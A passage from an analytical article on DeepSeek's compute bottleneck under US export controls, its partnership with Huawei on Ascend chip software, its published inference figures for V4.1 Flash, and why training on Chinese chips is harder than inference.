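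Supporters of the controls argue that they keep China behind by denying it compute. The consultancy Trivium China described China's weakness in much the same way on 24 July, in *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). In the minutes that Zhang saw, Liang names restrictions on buying advanced processors and lower Chinese investment as causes of the gap.

The second cause, lack of money, has become less important for DeepSeek. It has raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in its two rounds, three times what it planned to raise when Liang spoke. DeepSeek should now be able to catch up quickly if money was the main constraint. If the controls were, much of the money will remain unspent or go to sellers who charge a large premium. In May, Liang doubted that he could find even 20 billion yuan worth of cards in 2026, which favours the supporters' view that the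 controls are the main constraint.

But Liang also had a motive to blame a shortage of compute, because he was asking investors to pay for more. His complaint about labelled data shows that the controls don't explain the entire lag. And if DeepSeek can obtain restricted cards, some are getting past the controls, though evidently fewer than Liang wants.

Opponents reply that the controls push China to replace American technology. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* made a related argument in early 2025, when DeepSeek's models performed very well with much less computing power than American ones. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says in World Trade Scanner's *Huawei in AI Partnership with DeepSeek* that the controls "are forcing China to build an alternative stack." Liang made nearly the same point to investors, saying that Chinese chips would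 struggle in a market where he could buy Nvidia's.

Liang's remarks are good evidence on this point because he was describing his own choices. He would have bought Nvidia's cards if he could, and Huawei would have lost a demanding customer. Lifting the controls would not necessarily undo their effect. The US approved H200 sales in January, but shipments still stalled, and Beijing had its own reasons for wanting Chinese chips.

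In March 2025, the think tank CSIS argued in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that export controls would work only if the US prevented large-scale smuggling and stopped Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. CSIS thought that even then the controls could only slow China down.

By those conditions, the supporters have the better case for the next year or two. Huawei's chips are becoming a viable alternative in software, but Huawei can't make nearly enough of them. The opponents' case gets stronger towards 2030, when Huawei may have both good enough software and enough chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of a several-year delay. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2030 will value it highly, while those more concerned about who sells the world its chips in 2035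 may not.

### New tools for Huawei's chips

On 30 September, DeepSeek released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips that it had developed with Huawei's support. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that the two companies had also worked on a "supernode" of 128 Ascend 950s, improving its calculations and the communication between its chips. DeepSeek promoted TileLang, the programming language Liang had praised in May, as simpler than Nvidia's CUDA.

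The release included libraries for most of a large model's computation. DeepGEMM multiplies large tables of numbers. DeepEP moves data between chips in mixture-of-experts models, where the parts of the network that process a word may be on different chips. FlashMLA handles attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the earlier ones. DeepSeek had first written all three for Nvidia's hardware.

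*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. This fits Liang's explanation that he was buying Ascend chips mainly to help Huawei improve its software.

Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI had judged the same software to be years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel had the advantage of examining DeepSeek's new code and testing an Ascend 950PR themselves. But DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at writing such code and wrote it for their own models, so a lab with a different model design would still have more work to do.

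Shan and Patel also found signs of Huawei's manufacturing trouble. Only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells several versions of the 950 and pairs the weaker processors with the weaker memory. Two buyers with the same number of Ascend 950s may therefore have quite different amounts of compute.

### V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950

On 20 October, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash by the next day, when Shan and Patel published their analysis of it. On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses on Huawei's Ascend chips to DeepInfer and said those chips were already handling substantial live traffic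 for V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek supported the statement with figures from its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes them as a two-hour snapshot, and 凤凰网科技 gives the details.

| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token of the answer | 0.277 seconds |
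| Output speed for each request | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Input processed per chip, without the cache | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Input processed per chip, with the cache | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

Caching explains the figure of 929,600 tokens a second. When a user continues a long conversation, or an agent works through the same files again, the computer can reuse its stored results for text it has already read. Only 2.8% of the average request, or about 2,760 tokens, was new. The chip actually processes 26,030 new tokens a second, and dividing that by 2.8% gives 929,600. DeepSeek's service still responds quickly, but a service whose requests repeated less text would get much less throughput from the same chips.

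Huawei's chips appear to comfortably meet Liang's rule that equipment should pay for itself in about ten months, even though servers, networking and electricity cost extra. A chip that earned 117.9 yuan an hour around the clock would bring in about 86,000 yuan a month. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, or 134,000 yuan. The chip would earn that back in under two months, or in a little over six if it brought in only a quarter as much.

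DeepSeek did not disclose how many Ascend chips it uses or what share of its traffic they handle. If each chip brought in 117.9 yuan an hour around the clock, about 6,500 chips would generate $1 billion a year, which was DeepSeek's annualized revenue in late September. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 chips, so either many of them were not serving customers or a normal hour brings in much less than the snapshot suggests. In both cases, a few thousand chips could carry "substantial" traffic.

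Liang did not specify in the transcript which version of the Ascend 950 DeepSeek would get. The machine in the snapshot used the 950DT, the version with faster memory that was due in the fourth quarter, so Huawei had delivered at least some on time. The machine was apparently a 128-chip supernode, far smaller than the system of up to 8,192 chips that Huawei planned. Liang's claim that Huawei's large supernode could fully replace Nvidia's systems has not been tested publicly.

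Chinese state media presented the release as a success for domestic technology. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reported that Huawei-linked shares surged the next day. But two of those shares had hit their daily limit for the fifth day in a row, so their rally began before DeepSeek's announcement.

### Why training is harder

The December figures are for inference, which means running a finished model. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the computer does about two calculations per active parameter for each new token. In training, the computer must also work backwards from the model's errors to calculate how each active parameter should change. This raises the total to about six calculations per active parameter for each token and requires the chips to keep many intermediate results in memory.

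The larger problem is that the chips in a training run depend on one another, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest. If a chip fails while processing a customer's request, however, the operator can send the request to another group of chips.

If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of 128 would have a failure about every two weeks. A training run on 16,000 chips would have one about every three hours, and a run on 200,000, the number Liang thought a US-scale model would need, would have one every 13 minutes. Unless the software can work around the fault, the whole run has to restart from its last saved state. The 16,000 chips would also fill 125 supernodes of 128 chips each, and data passing between supernodes would have to use slower links.

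Huawei's chips are also harder to use for research than for serving customers. Engineers can spend weeks tuning the code for a model that will serve customers for months, but researchers keep trying new designs, and their experiments slow down if each one needs new routines for the chips. TileLang should help because it makes these routines quicker to write.

DeepSeek's September tools are useful for training too, because it also depends on fast multiplication and communication. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 had already shown that a company can complete a large training run on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek's own known attempt, with R2, failed, and in its December announcement, as quoted by 钛媒体, the company claimed only that Chinese chips can provide inference to the highest standard. Huawei said in September that it expected customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027.

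Running V4.1 Flash on Ascends may free more of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for research. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarizes research by brokers who expect Ascends to serve customers and Nvidia's chips to be used for developing new models. If DeepSeek had been using half of its Nvidia chips to answer requests, moving those requests to Huawei's chips would double the number available for research. DeepSeek would need fewer Nvidia chips in total but would still rely on them for its most important work.

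### What the new money has bought

Little is publicly known about which chips DeepSeek has bought since July. No report gives a number, and it is unclear whether the large Nvidia deliveries that Liang expected over the summer arrived. The clearest addition is the 16,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Huawei had allotted them before the first funding round closed. They would cost about $320 million, less than 2% of the money from the two rounds.

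DeepInfer supports Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200 and GB300, according to TechNode's December article. Engineers need access to such chips to test and tune code for them. DeepSeek may own some, but it could also have rented a few abroad or written the code for foreign users of its open models, so Blackwell support is weak evidence of a large purchase.

DeepSeek has few good legal options for buying Nvidia's chips in quantity. If the H200 shipments resumed, it would need about 125,000 H200s to match the 50,000 GB300s that Liang thought necessary for a US-scale training run, and it would have to satisfy the rule on military use. The Information reported that DeepSeek enlarged its second funding round partly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive, which suggests that it still intends to buy them, with or without a clear legal route.
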